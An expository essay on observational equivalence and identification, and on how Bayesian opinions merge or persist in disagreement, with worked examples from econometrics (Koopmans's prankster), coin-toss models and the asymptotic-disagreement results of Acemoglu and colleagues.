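# Observational equivalence and hypotheses that near-term evidence cannot distinguish

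## What does it mean for two hypotheses to be observationally equivalent?

Two hypotheses are observationally equivalent when they give the same probability to everything that anyone could observe, so no evidence can favour one over the other. The term comes from econometrics, the use of statistics to estimate economic relationships. Philosophers of science discuss a closely related idea called underdetermination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of a survey in which children who play violent video games are also more aggressive in the playground. The games might make children aggressive, aggressive children might seek out the games, or neglect at home might produce both habits. Any of these would explain the correlation, so we cannot tell from the correlation alone which is true.

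A weaker form of observational equivalence matters at least as much in practice. Two hypotheses may make the same predictions about everything observable before some date and differ only afterwards, so someone who has to act before that date cannot use observations to tell which is right. Many disputes about the long-run future are like this, including some about artificial intelligence. People can expect the same results from a policy over the next few years and still disagree about whether it makes the far future better or worse.

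### Odds and likelihood ratios

Here, a hypothesis is a claim about the world definite enough to assign probabilities to observations. The observable data are whatever a person could record, such as coin tosses, prices, or the results of a blood test. A person's prior is the probability she gives a hypothesis before considering a piece of evidence, and her posterior is the probability she gives it afterward. The likelihood of the evidence on a hypothesis is how probable that evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. The likelihood ratio is the likelihood on one hypothesis divided by the likelihood on a rival.

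Bayes's rule ties these together. For two rival hypotheses H₁ and H₂ and evidence E, its odds form is

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₂)]

or, as Arbital's *Bayes' rule* puts it in words, prior odds times likelihood ratio yield posterior odds. Suppose a doctor thinks disease A three times as probable as disease B, and a test then comes back with a result four times as likely under B as under A. Her odds go from 3:1 in favour of A to 3:4. Nothing else about the test matters to the comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* is explicit that evidence influences the rule only through the likelihood ratio.

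If the ratio is 1, the doctor's odds stay the same. More tests of the same sort do not help, because the ratios for independent pieces of evidence multiply, and one times one is one. A hundred independent observations that each favour A by only 1.1 to 1 would multiply her odds by almost 14,000, while a million observations with a ratio of exactly 1 would leave them at 3:1. *Beyond Prediction* (2026), a statistics paper on inferring hidden quantities from the responses they produce, similarly notes that repeated observation can separate distributions that are close to each other, but never distributions that are identical.

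### Supply, demand and a prankster

Economists met this problem early. According to Lewbel's survey *The Identification Zoo* (2018), Philip Wright was apparently the first to recognise it. In 1915 he pointed out that what looked like an upward-sloping demand curve for pig iron was really a supply curve. A demand curve gives the quantity that buyers want at each price, and a supply curve gives the quantity that sellers offer. Market records contain only one price and one quantity for each period, the point where the two curves crossed, and both curves shift between periods for unrecorded reasons. In Wright's case the demand curve had been moving, and its movements had traced out the supply curve.

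Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, used such a market to show that longer records would not help. Take some illustrative numbers, with q for quantity, p for price, and u and v for unrecorded shifts that average out to zero:

demand: q = 100 − p + u

supply: q = 10 + p + v

Koopmans imagined a prankster who knows the true equations and mixes them. He adds two thirds of the demand equation to one third of the supply equation to get q = 70 − p/3 + (2u + v)/3, which he announces as the demand equation. He then adds two fifths of demand to three fifths of supply to get q = 46 + p/5 + (2u + 3v)/5, which he announces as supply. Every recorded price and quantity satisfies both true equations, so it also satisfies any mixture of them. In the false pair, as in the true one, demand falls and supply rises as the price rises. Both pairs imply an average price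 of 45 and an average quantity of 55. Price and quantity data alone, however plentiful, cannot show that the announced equations are false. The economist would also need to know something else, such as that u and v are independent of each other, or that rainfall affects supply but not demand.

Although the two pairs of equations fit the data equally well, it matters which is true as soon as somebody intervenes. A tax of 10 on each unit sold would lower average sales from 55 to 50 under the true equations, but only to 53.75 under the prankster's, a quarter of the drop. A finance minister with only the untaxed records could not tell which to expect.

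The general definitions came a year later. Koopmans and Reiersol (1950), in *The Identification of Structural Characteristics*, use the word "structure" for a complete account S of how the data arise: the equations, together with the probability distribution of everything unobserved. A "model" is the set of structures that the investigator is willing to consider. Each structure generates one probability distribution H(y | S) for the observable data y, and two structures S and S\* are observationally equivalent when

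H(y | S) = H(y | S\*) for all y.

A quantity is identifiable when it has the same value in every structure that is equivalent to the true one. If a parameter θ labels the whole structure, this means that different values of θ must produce different distributions of the observable data.

Data that cannot fully distinguish between hypotheses may still narrow them down. In the economics dictionary entry *identification*, Dufour and Hsiao (2008) consider a measurement whose average is the difference of two unknown numbers, μ₁ − μ₂. Enough data will determine the difference. But if the difference is 5, the data fit 7 and 2 exactly as well as 105 and 100, so the difference is identifiable and the two numbers are not. In other cases, the data narrow an unknown to a range of values. Someone who spent $10 on apples at $1 and oranges at $2 cannot have bought six oranges, but may have bought any number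 up to five. Econometricians call the values that remain possible the identified set.

Observationally equivalent hypotheses remain so however large the sample is. Koopmans set sampling error aside by supposing that the investigator knows the exact distribution of the data, which no finite record can supply, and asking what she could infer even then. Fisher, in *Statistical Identifiability*, adds that the difficulty remains when there is no randomness at all. Collecting more data of the same kind therefore helps when an estimate is noisy, but not when the quantity is not identifiable.

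An investigator can make the quantity identifiable by adding an assumption. If we know that μ₂ is three times μ₁, for instance, their difference determines both. Koopmans and Reiersol warned that scientific honesty requires such assumptions to come from prior knowledge of the subject, and perhaps from considerations of simplicity, but not from the wish to have an answer. This matters because two investigators can make different assumptions and each obtain a precise estimate, with nothing in the data to contradict either one.

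### Alice, Bob and the coin

Differences in prior belief survive in the same way. Suppose that Alice and Bob cannot see a coin but hear reports of how it lands. They consider three hypotheses: the coin always lands heads, the coin is fair but the reporter announces only heads, or the coin is fair and the reporter announces every toss. They cannot tell from a silence whether anyone has tossed the coin. Every report they receive is "heads".

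| Hypothesis | Probability that n reports are all heads | Alice before | Alice in the limit | Bob before | Bob in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always heads | 1 | 40% | 2/3 | 20% | 1/3 |
| Fair, only heads announced | 1 | 20% | 1/3 | 40% | 2/3 |
| Fair, every toss announced | 1/2ⁿ | 40% | 0 | 40% | 0 |

If an honest reporter is flipping a fair coin, ten heads in a row have a probability of 1 in 1,024, so hearing them lowers the probability of that hypothesis from 40% to less than 0.1% for both listeners. The other two hypotheses gain the lost probability in proportion to what each listener had already assigned them. The likelihood ratio between those two is 1 for every report, so their relative odds never change. Even after a billion heads, Alice still thinks the trick coin is twice as probable as the selective reporter, and Bob still holds the opposite odds.

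Alice and Bob always make the same forecasts about what they will hear next. Before the first report, both give heads a probability of 80%, and after ten reports, both give it more than 99.9%. (The merging theorem of Blackwell and Dubins, stated in QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, also suggests that people who share their data forever should come to agree on predictions, given a condition on their priors.) But if someone tossed the coin in front of them, Alice would give heads a probability of 5/6 and Bob would give it 2/3.

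Data cannot change the odds between observationally equivalent hypotheses, but they can make a person much more confident in one without providing evidence against the other. In the example, Alice's probability for the trick coin rose from 40% to 67% because the data counted against a different hypothesis, even though no report can distinguish the trick coin from the selective reporter. The example therefore calls for care with a common way of stating the Bayesian lesson, such as Dufour and Hsiao's statement that an experiment can make the posterior differ from the prior only if the parameter is identifiable.

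Selective reporting occurs in practice, not only in philosophers' examples. Lewbel lists Abraham Wald's wartime study of where aircraft had been hit among the early identification problems. The analysts could examine only the planes that returned.

### Equivalent with respect to which data?

Alice and Bob could settle their argument by walking into the room with the coin, but some pairs of hypotheses agree on all possible data. For example, René Descartes imagined an all-powerful demon who produces in a person exactly the experiences that a world of rocks and trees would have produced. No instrument or experiment, now or later, could give a likelihood ratio other than 1 between the demon and the ordinary world, so what a person believes about the demon has to come from her prior. Philosophers disagree about how often serious scientific theories are equivalent in this way. Some suspect that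 two such theories are the same theory stated in different words.

The coin and the market are examples of a milder equivalence, which holds only for the kind of data now collected. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Temporal Observation Protocols* (2026) defines equivalent accounts as those that yield the same distribution under a given observation protocol. Further sampling under that protocol cannot separate them, but a different protocol might. Epidemiologists often face this problem. *Identifiability and Information-Based Inference for Epidemic Transmission Models Under Partial Observation* (2026) describes how incomplete records of who met whom can make infection spreading inside a group hard to tell from infection arriving from outside. Patchy reporting of symptoms can likewise mix up facts about the disease with facts about the reporting, an accidental version of the coin reporter's trick.

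Two hypotheses can also be equivalent only up to a date t, meaning that they give the same probability to every record that could exist before t. The likelihood ratio between them then stays at 1 until t, whatever they imply about the time after. Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction" is the textbook case. One hypothesis is that all emeralds are green. The other is that emeralds first examined before some future date are green, and all the rest are blue. Every emerald examined so far fits both. Even observers with perfect instruments who examined every emerald within reach could not distinguish the hypotheses before that date, because the observation that would do so does not exist yet. Most people readily dismiss the second hypothesis because their priors favor the first.

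Disputes about the far future are usually like this. Suppose two people disagree about how a decision made now will have affected the world in three hundred years. Someone alive then might settle much of the disagreement by looking around, so the hypotheses, unlike those of the demon and the real world, are not equivalent for all possible data. But the two people cannot go and look, as Alice and Bob could. They may both agree that the next decade will go the same way whichever of them is right, and they have to choose during that decade.

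It is often debatable whether two such hypotheses really are equivalent up to a date, because a forecast about the distant future normally rests on a claim about how things work, and that mechanism may have observable effects early. Exact equivalence is probably rare outside constructed examples, but when time is short, nearly equivalent hypotheses can be almost as hard to tell apart. If each year's evidence favours one hypothesis by only 1.02 to 1, ten years of it multiply the odds by about 1.22. A person who began by thinking the other hypothesis four times as probable will still think it more than three times as probable.

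## If two people see the same evidence for ever, what do they come to agree on?

If two people start out agreeing on what is possible and then watch the same data for ever, they come to agree on the probability of anything the data may still show. The mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved this in 1962. Philosophers took it up because it seemed to answer the old complaint that Bayesian conclusions depend on priors people are free to choose. How well it does so depends on the theorem's assumptions and on what is left out when the agreement covers only future data.

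### The theorem

Let Alice and Bob watch a coin together, toss after toss, without end. Each has a probability for every event in the infinite sequence of results, from "the third toss lands heads" to "the share of heads tends to one half". Write Q for Alice's probabilities and P for Bob's. After n tosses both condition on the same record, and each then has a probability distribution over the whole rest of the sequence. The total variation distance between those two distributions is

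dₙ = the largest gap |Q(A | first n tosses) − P(A | first n tosses)| over all events A.

It is 0 when they agree about everything and 1 when they disagree as much as two people can. Blackwell and Dubins proved that

if Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, then dₙ → 0 with Q-probability 1.

Absolute continuity here means that Q(A) = 0 whenever P(A) = 0. In *Bayesian Merging of Opinions and Algorithmic Randomness* (2022), Zaffora Blando interprets this as Alice being at least as dogmatic as Bob, since she rules out everything he rules out and perhaps more.

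Absolute continuity must hold for every event, including those that no finite record could settle, so it requires more than agreement about which finite records are possible. Suppose Alice is certain that a coin lands heads 75% of the time and Bob is certain that the figure is 30%. Both give positive probability to every finite run of heads and tails, so neither will ever see anything they had thought impossible. But Alice gives probability 1 to the long-run share of heads being 75%, and Bob gives it probability 0. Absolute continuity therefore fails, dₙ stays at 1, and their forecasts for the next toss remain 45 percentage points apart however long they watch.

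"With Q-probability 1" refers to Alice's own probabilities, so she is as good as certain that her probabilities and Bob's will merge. Bob can say the same only if absolute continuity also holds in the other direction. Probability 1 still allows exceptions. When an infinitely fine dart is thrown at a line, each point has probability zero of being hit, yet the dart lands on one of them.

The theorem also requires both people to take the same data at face value and to have countably additive probabilities. Countable additivity means that, for any infinite list of mutually exclusive events, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their separate probabilities.

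### Why opinions merge

The proof follows a likelihood ratio. Let Zₙ be the probability that Alice gave to the record so far, divided by the probability that Bob gave to it. Suppose that for the next toss Alice gives heads probability a and Bob gives it b. If heads comes up, the ratio changes by a factor of a/b, and if tails comes up, by (1 − a)/(1 − b). Bob's expectation of that factor is

b × a/b + (1 − b) × (1 − a)/(1 − b) = 1,

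so by his lights the expected value of the next ratio is always the current one. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale, and a martingale that never falls below zero settles down to a limit.

Absolute continuity identifies the limit. It guarantees that there is a density Z of Q with respect to P, a function that turns Bob's probabilities into Alice's when one uses it to reweight them. Zₙ is then Bob's expectation of Z given the first n tosses, and it converges to Z, which by Alice's lights is never zero. QuantEcon derives the distance between the two forecasts from these quantities:

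dₙ = E_P[ |Z − Zₙ| given the first n tosses ] / 2Zₙ.

The numerator shrinks to zero while the denominator approaches a positive number. In other words, once the ratio has almost stopped changing, later evidence can't favour either Alice or Bob by much. This is possible only if they give nearly the same probabilities to whatever comes next.

### Ten, a hundred and a thousand tosses

Now suppose that neither of them is certain of the coin's bias p, its chance of landing heads. Alice expects p to be low, with prior density 8(1 − p)⁷, and Bob expects it to be high, with prior density 8p⁷. After k heads in n tosses, Alice's probability that the next toss lands heads is (k + 1)/(n + 9) and Bob's is (k + 8)/(n + 9). The table is for a coin that lands heads about 65% of the time.

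| Tosses | Heads | Alice: next is heads | Bob: next is heads | Gap on the next toss | Largest gap on any future event, dₙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 11.1% | 88.9% | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 6 | 36.8% | 73.7% | 0.37 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 65 | 60.6% | 67.0% | 0.064 | 0.52 |
| 1,000 | 650 | 64.5% | 65.2% | 0.007 | 0.18 |

(The distances for 100 and 1,000 tosses are QuantEcon's averages over many records from such a coin.)

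After 1,000 tosses, Alice and Bob differ by less than one percentage point on the next toss, but they still differ by about 18 points on some other events. For example, Alice gives roughly 41% to the share of heads settling above 64.9%, and Bob gives 59%. Each has narrowed the bias down to within a point or two, but the centres of their estimates are 0.7 points apart, which is enough to produce this gap on a question about the infinite future. The gap on the next toss shrinks like 1/n, while the largest gap over all events shrinks only like 1/√n, so halving the largest gap takes about four times as many tosses. The likelihood ratio settles at ((1 − p)/p)⁷, so for this coin Bob's prior made the record about 76 times as probable as Alice's did.

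A third person who knew that the bias was exactly 65% would never merge with Alice or Bob in this sense. They spread their probability over a continuum of biases, so they give exactly 65% probability zero. Their distance from her therefore stays at 1, although their forecasts for the next toss approach hers. For the same reason, the Blackwell–Dubins theorem does not strictly cover the coin in the table. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem explains why Alice and Bob merge with each other in that example.

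### What merging leaves out

Merging concerns only events in the observed sequence, so it could not settle Alice and Bob's earlier dispute over the trick coin and the selective reporter. Belot, a philosopher of science, gives an even simpler example. Someone wants to learn from the tosses alone whether a coin favours heads or tails by two to one, and whether it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. They will eventually learn which side it favours, but never which kind of coin it is.

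The theorem also gives no rate of convergence. QuantEcon simulated 80 coins with biases drawn from Alice's prior, and after 2,000 tosses the average distance was still 0.30. Agreement was slowest for coins that landed heads fewer than four times in a thousand, because Bob initially thought such coins were almost impossible.

The distance can even grow at first. Suppose Bob gives each of five suspects a 20% chance of having committed a crime, while Alice gives the first 0%, the next three 20% each, and the fifth 40%. They start 0.2 apart. A clue then reveals whether the culprit is among the first two suspects or the last three. The distance rises to 0.5 if the culprit is among the first two, and falls only to 0.17 otherwise. Before seeing the clue, Bob should expect it to leave them 0.3 apart on average, although the next clue may settle the case. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which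 concerns only the limit, but it makes the theorem a poor guide for anyone who has to decide by a deadline.

### The charge that priors are subjective

Subjective Bayesians, among them Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, held that rationality requires only that a person's probabilities be coherent. Critics objected that this permits prejudice, since two scientists could draw opposite conclusions from one experiment and both be rational. Objective Bayesians responded by restricting the permissible priors, for example by appealing to symmetry. Subjective Bayesians replied that the choice of prior hardly matters in the long run.

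Savage gave an early version of the argument in 1954. In 1963 he, Ward Edwards and Harold Lindman called the approximate merging of opinions "one reason why empirical research is called 'objective'". Patrick Suppes wrote in 1966 that a well-designed experiment will "swamp" divergent priors. Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir proved a version in 1982 for probabilities over the sentences of a formal language, which brought the result closer to the theories that philosophers of science discuss. The idea goes back to Charles Peirce, who wanted a method of inquiry that would bring everyone to the same final conclusion.

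John Earman complained in *Bayes or Bust?* (1992) that "almost surely", the mathematician's phrase for "with probability 1", sometimes serves as "a rug under which some unpleasant facts are swept". Clark Glymour had made a similar complaint in 1980 about a related theorem on convergence to the truth. He objected that it shows only that a rational Bayesian is certain he will reach the truth, not that he will. If Alice's certainty that her opinions and Bob's will merge comes from her own prior, a critic who distrusts that prior has little reason to be reassured by her certainty.

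### Belot on Bayesian pride

In *Bayesian Orgulity* ("orgulity" is an archaic word for pride), Belot (2013) turns this complaint into an argument against Bayesianism as an account of rationality. He targets the theorem that Glymour had in mind. By that theorem, a Bayesian gives probability 1 to her opinion converging to the truth about any event that the whole sequence of data will settle, however hard the problem.

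In one of Belot's problems, an agent sees the binary digits of a number one at a time and judges whether the number is rational. The digits of a rational number eventually repeat. Suppose the agent is open-minded, meaning that no finite string of digits fixes her opinion for good. A long enough repeating stretch will persuade her that the number is rational, and a long enough break in the pattern will persuade her that it is not, so a sequence that keeps alternating between the two can keep her changing her mind for ever. Belot shows that the sequences on which she succeeds form what topologists call a meagre set, one made up of countably many pieces, none of which is dense in any interval, so in that sense failure is typical. Yet the agent gives failure probability zero, and under her theory of rationality she may not give it a higher one.

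Topological size is not obviously a good guide to what people should expect. The sequences of tosses in which the share of heads tends to any limit are also a meagre (topologically small) set, yet a person tossing a fair coin is surely right to expect one of them. *Pride and Probability* narrows the disagreement between the topological and probabilistic standards by showing that, for several natural classes of problems, convergence to the truth is typical in the topological sense too. However, every sufficiently complex class contains problems for which it is not.

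Huttegger offers a more direct reply in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* (2015). In the limit the agent has made all the observations, so Huttegger regards knowing the truth about them as a minimal requirement on learning from experience. He recommends reading the theorem as a claim about arbitrarily large but finite bodies of data. On this reading, for any margin of error, the agent expects that enough observations will very probably bring her that close to the truth. A Bayesian can also escape Belot's conclusion by giving up countable additivity, which the convergence theorems assume, because she can then coherently doubt that she will converge.

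I doubt that Belot's examples are a reason to distrust Bayesian updating in ordinary problems, and Huttegger's finite reading makes them much less worrying.

However, the number of observations needed under the finite reading depends on the agent's prior and on the problem, and neither theorem gives that number.

### Consensus or polarization

In *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* (2018), Nielsen and Stewart argue that rationality does not require absolute continuity, the theorem's main condition, and that the condition is a strange measure of how much two people have in common. It can hold when Alice gives an event 99% and Bob gives it 1%, but if she gives it one in a million and he gives it zero, Alice's probabilities are not absolutely continuous with respect to his. Advising everyone never to rule anything out does not help, because in a large enough space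 of possibilities every prior must give some of them probability zero.

They therefore keep only a weaker condition, that Bob thinks possible every finite record that Alice thinks possible. Alice's probabilities then split into two parts:

Q = δQₐ + (1 − δ)Qₛ.

The part Qₐ of Alice's prior is absolutely continuous with respect to Bob's prior P, while the part Qₛ gives probability 1 to some event that P gives probability 0. The weight δ on Qₐ measures how far absolute continuity holds. If the shared evidence eventually settles every event in question, Alice must give probability δ to merging with Bob and probability 1 − δ to polarizing, meaning that the distance dₙ between them tends to 1. She gives probability 0 to that distance settling at an intermediate value, such as 0.6, or never converging. The proof treats Alice as if a coin toss had selected Qₐ with probability δ and Qₛ otherwise.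 If Qₐ is selected, the Blackwell–Dubins theorem applies. If Qₛ is selected, she and Bob give probabilities 1 and 0 to the same event, and conditioning cannot change either. It follows that absolute continuity is necessary as well as sufficient for certainty of merging, which Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had proved in 1994.

In one of QuantEcon's exercises, Alice thinks every bias of a coin between 0 and 1 is equally likely, while Bob considers only biases below one half. Here δ is one half for Alice, so she gives even odds to consensus and polarization. Bob is certain that they will agree. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, his belief will concentrate just below one half, and he will keep forecasting about a 50% chance of heads.

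How alarming this is depends on δ. Vovk's *Convergence of opinions* (2023) describes two forecasters who agree perfectly except about two events, where one forecaster gives each event a chance of one in a million and the other gives it zero. The classical theorem does not apply to them, but by Nielsen and Stewart's law each would still be 99.9999% sure of consensus. Forecasters who are polarized in Nielsen and Stewart's sense can also agree a great deal in practice. Suppose Bob expects a series of measurements to average zero, and Alice expects the mth to be higher by 2/√m, with the same random noise. Their forecasts for the next measurement, or the next thousand, draw together as the data come in, but dₙ remains 1 for ever because their small differences never stop adding up. Weak merging is Kalai and Lehrer's term for agreement over every fixed stretch of the future. Lehrer and Smorodinsky's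 *Compatible Measures and Merging* (1996) studies broader conditions for merging than absolute continuity.

Over short periods, shared evidence can move people further apart even if they meet the theorem's condition. In a 1979 experiment, Charles Lord and colleagues showed the same conflicting studies of the death penalty to supporters and opponents, and both groups became more convinced of their original views. Two psychologists later wrote that no normative strategy for handling evidence could produce such behaviour. Nielsen and Stewart disagree, and give a small counterexample. Alice gives a claim G a probability of 10%, and Bob gives it 90%. Both think a coin is fair and unconnected with G, so both give 50% to the statement "either G is true and the coin lands heads, or G is false and it lands tails". When the coin lands heads, Alice's probability for the statement drops to 10% and Bob's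 rises to 90%, though neither has made a mistake. They diverge because the likelihood of heads, given the statement, depends on what each of them already believes about G. The example shows that the divergence in the experiment does not prove that people reasoned badly, though it does not show that they reasoned well.

Vovk's theorem replaces the condition on priors with a betting test. A sceptic who bets against both forecasters at the odds they announce has a strategy which guarantees that either the forecasts converge in total variation or his winnings against at least one forecaster grow without limit. In the example of the 70% coin, he could grow rich by betting on heads at Bob's odds. Persistent disagreement then discredits at least one forecaster, although, as Vovk concedes, this result too is only asymptotic. Zaffora Blando looks for a more natural condition on the priors themselves.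 She considers agents whose priors a computer could calculate, and calls a sequence random for such an agent if it passes all the statistical tests of a certain computable kind, such as having the right long-run share of heads. For most of the standard definitions of randomness, if two agents agree on which sequences are random, their opinions will merge. This condition still requires them to start with substantial agreement about the broad regularities to expect in the data.

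### Uncertain evidence and vague opinions

So far Alice and Bob have seen each toss clearly. Suppose instead that they hear the results over a crackling line, and that after one toss both are 80% sure they heard "heads". Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases, now called Jeffrey conditioning. For any event A,

new P(A) = 0.8 × old P(A | heads) + 0.2 × old P(A | tails).

If they had been 100% sure, this would be ordinary conditioning.

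Huttegger (2015) proved in *Merging of Opinions and Probability Kinematics* that merging extends to evidence that is uncertain but "solid", as when both people come away with the same probability, say 80%. The proof also requires, among other conditions, that each person expects their future probabilities to equal their present ones on average. Merging does not hold in general for "fluid" evidence, whose effect depends on what a person believed before. Suppose Alice starts at 11% for heads and Bob at 89%, and both take the sound on the line to favour heads by four to one. Alice moves to 33% and Bob to 97%, so the same sound has not given them the same evidence about the toss. Even when opinions merge under Jeffrey's rule, they may settle at a probability such as 80% rather than reach certainty.

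Some opinions are too vague for a single number. If Alice will say only that an event has a probability between 10% and 90%, a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions, may describe her opinion better. Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld proved in 1990 that all the distributions in such a set merge as evidence accumulates if they agree on which events have probability zero and if the set consists of all the weighted averages of finitely many distributions. The largest disagreement in the set is always between two of those original distributions, so once every pair of them is close, all the averages are close too. This reasoning fails with infinitely many original distributions, because at every stage some pair may still be far apart.

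Stewart and Nielsen's *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence* (2018) combines the two extensions. It shows that, under Huttegger's conditions, a credal set of this kind also narrows towards a single distribution when the evidence is uncertain. The paper applies this result to the philosopher Isaac Levi's proposal for groups that disagree. Levi suggested that the members start with every weighted average of their opinions as their common position, which commits them to very little, and let inquiry narrow it down. If the group is finite and its members agree on which events have probability zero, the theorem guarantees that their common position will narrow to a single distribution in the limit.

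## Why can people agree on all the data and still disagree about the cause?

The Blackwell–Dubins theorem guarantees agreement about future data, but most disputes are about the cause of the data, such as whether a drug works or whether a government is hiding a weapon. If people are unsure how the data relate to their cause, they can disagree about the cause forever, even after they come to agree completely about the data.

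*Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2006) models how people can see the same data and still disagree. Economists usually assume that everybody in a model starts from the same prior, on the grounds that long shared experience would have removed any differences. The paper examines whether it would. It gives the example of the argument over whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Experts had access to the same data, and those who believed the weapons existed presumably thought that reports to the contrary were biased. The experts could have agreed on how often such reports would appear and still disagreed about whether the weapons existed.

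### Residue at seven sites in ten

Suppose Alice and Bob want to know whether a country has a covert nuclear programme (state A) or not (state B). Inspectors test one site after another, and each test either finds residue (signal a) or finds none (signal b). Alice starts with a probability of 1/3 for state A and Bob with 2/3.

Both think that, in the long run, either 70% or 30% of the sites will show residue. If there is a programme, they assign a probability of 0.9 to the 70% rate and 0.1 to the 30% rate, which would mean the programme is well hidden. If there is no programme, they assign 0.9 to the 30% rate and 0.1 to the 70% rate, which would mean natural ore or bad instruments are producing the residue. In the table, the inspectors find residue at 70% of the sites.

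| Sites tested | With residue | Alice: next site has residue | Bob: next site has residue | Alice: programme exists | Bob: programme exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 44.7% | 55.3% | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| 10 | 7 | 67.8% | 69.2% | 77.6% | 93.3% |
| 100 | 70 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 81.8% | 94.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 700,000 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 81.8% | 94.7% |

After 100 sites, Alice and Bob both know that the long-run share is 70%, and they make the same forecasts from then on. That share could still come from a programme with ordinary signals or from no programme with misleading ones, and the tests cannot distinguish these two observationally equivalent explanations. Alice and Bob both thought a 70% share nine times as likely with a programme as without one, so each multiplies the prior odds of a programme by nine. Alice's odds go from 1:2 to 9:2 and Bob's from 2:1 to 18:1, and testing more sites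 doesn't change them further.

### The limiting posterior

The general formula comes from Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*. Let π be a person's prior probability for state A, and let ρ be the long-run share of a signals. Before seeing any signals, the person has a probability density f_A(ρ) for that share if the state is A, and a density f_B(ρ) if it is B. Assume that both densities are continuous and positive everywhere, so that the person rules out no share in either state. Then, as the number of signals n grows,

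P(A | first n signals) → 1 / (1 + [(1 − π)/π] × [f_B(ρ)/f_A(ρ)]).

This is Bayes's rule with the whole infinite record treated as one observation, the share ρ. To see why, suppose that k of the first n signals are a. In state A, the probability of that record is the average of pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ over all possible shares p, weighted by f_A(p). When n is large, pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ is negligible except where p is close to k/n, so the average depends on f_A only through its value near k/n. The same is true of f_B in state B. The other factors are the same in both states, so they cancel in Bayes's rule.

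Both densities are positive and finite at every share, so the limit is never 0 or 1, and nobody becomes certain of the state. Two people with the same densities but different priors always end with different probabilities. If their densities also differ, they end up agreeing only by coincidence.

Shared evidence can also create a lasting disagreement. Suppose Alice and Bob both give state A a 50% chance, then observe a share that Alice considers nine times as likely in state A as in the other state, and Bob one and a half times as likely. Alice ends up at 90% and Bob at 60%. In their earlier paper, Acemoglu and colleagues prove that if two people's likelihood ratios differ by at least some fixed amount at every share, there are starting opinions from which both people can know in advance that their disagreement will grow, whatever they observe.

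### People who are certain how the signals work

Leonard Savage's earlier theorem avoids this problem by assuming that people know exactly how likely each signal is in each state. If Alice is certain that the share of a's is 70% in state A and 30% in state B, she is certain that she will learn the state from the record. She and Bob will also eventually agree, even if he is certain of somewhat different figures, such as 72% and 28%.

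The assumption has an odd consequence when the record fits neither figure. Suppose 600 of the first 1,000 signals are a. Alice believes that a share that low had roughly one chance in a hundred billion in state A, and that a 60% share was far less likely still in state B. She therefore becomes almost certain of A, and she keeps forecasting 70% however long the share stays at 60%. Acemoglu and colleagues find this unappealing, because in practice someone who saw this record would start to question the model. They therefore ask what happens when people are only almost certain how the signals work.

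### Almost certain of learning, and of disagreeing

Asymptotic learning and asymptotic agreement need not occur together here. Asymptotic learning means that each person gives probability 1 to eventually becoming certain of the true state. Asymptotic agreement means that each person gives probability 1 to their opinions converging to the same limit.

In the paper's main example, each person is nearly sure that the share of a's will fall in a narrow band, but gives a small probability to the signals being uninformative. Suppose Alice is 99% sure that the share will be within half a percentage point of 70% in state A, or of 30% in state B. Bob is 99% sure that it will be within half a percentage point of 72% in state A, or of 28% in state B. Each gives the remaining 1% to the signals being uninformative, in which case every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely in either state. Alice again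 starts with a probability of 1/3 for state A, and Bob with 2/3.

| Long-run share of a's | Alice's limiting probability for A | Bob's limiting probability for A | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72% | 1/3 | nearly 1 | 2/3 |
| 70% | nearly 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 30% | nearly 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 28% | 1/3 | nearly 0 | 1/3 |
| Outside all four bands | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

If the share is 70%, Alice's density for it is about 9,900 times as high in state A as in state B, so she becomes practically certain of A. Bob gave that share almost no chance in either state, and only his 1% hypothesis allows for it. That hypothesis has no bearing on the state, so he returns to his prior. Whatever the share, their probabilities for A differ by at least about a third, and the smallest gap approaches 1/3 as their doubts vanish.

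Alice and Bob each still expect to learn the truth. Alice thinks there is a 99% chance that the share will land where she expects, which would make her nearly certain of the correct state. But she sees only about a 1 in 5,000 chance that it will land where Bob would learn anything. So she expects to discover the answer while Bob's belief stays the same, and Bob expects the reverse. Before the first signal, both expect their disagreement to grow from 1/3 to about 5/9 on average.

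Agreement is a stronger property than learning because it depends on both people's models. Alice can expect to learn if her own densities distinguish the states at the shares she thinks likely. To expect agreement, she also needs Bob's densities to distinguish the states at those shares, but Bob may consider them so improbable that his views about them are nearly arbitrary.

This can change how people behave before any evidence arrives. In an example from Acemoglu and colleagues, Alice owns an asset that will pay 1 in state A and nothing in state B. Bob can make her a take-it-or-leave-it offer now or after the signals. Alice values the asset at 1/3 and Bob values it at 2/3, so buying now at her valuation gives him an expected gain of 1/3. If he waits, he expects to learn the state while Alice's valuation stays at 1/3. He would then buy only in state A, where he would gain 2/3. He gives state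 A a probability of 2/3, so his expected gain from waiting is 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, and he waits. If both were certain how the signals worked, he would buy at once, because their valuations would converge and he would gain nothing by waiting.

### How general is the result?

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that as people's doubt about the signals shrinks, with their densities concentrating on a different share for each state, each person's probability of learning the truth approaches 1. But for every model in which people are certain how the signals work, there is a way to add a vanishingly small doubt that leaves both people almost sure of a lasting, substantial disagreement. This is true even if they initially expect exactly the same shares, because the construction moves their expectations apart by a tiny amount and makes the bands narrower than that gap.

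The theorem guarantees that some such doubt exists, but not every small doubt has this effect. For instance, if Alice and Bob have identical densities, their disagreement shrinks to zero as the doubt does.
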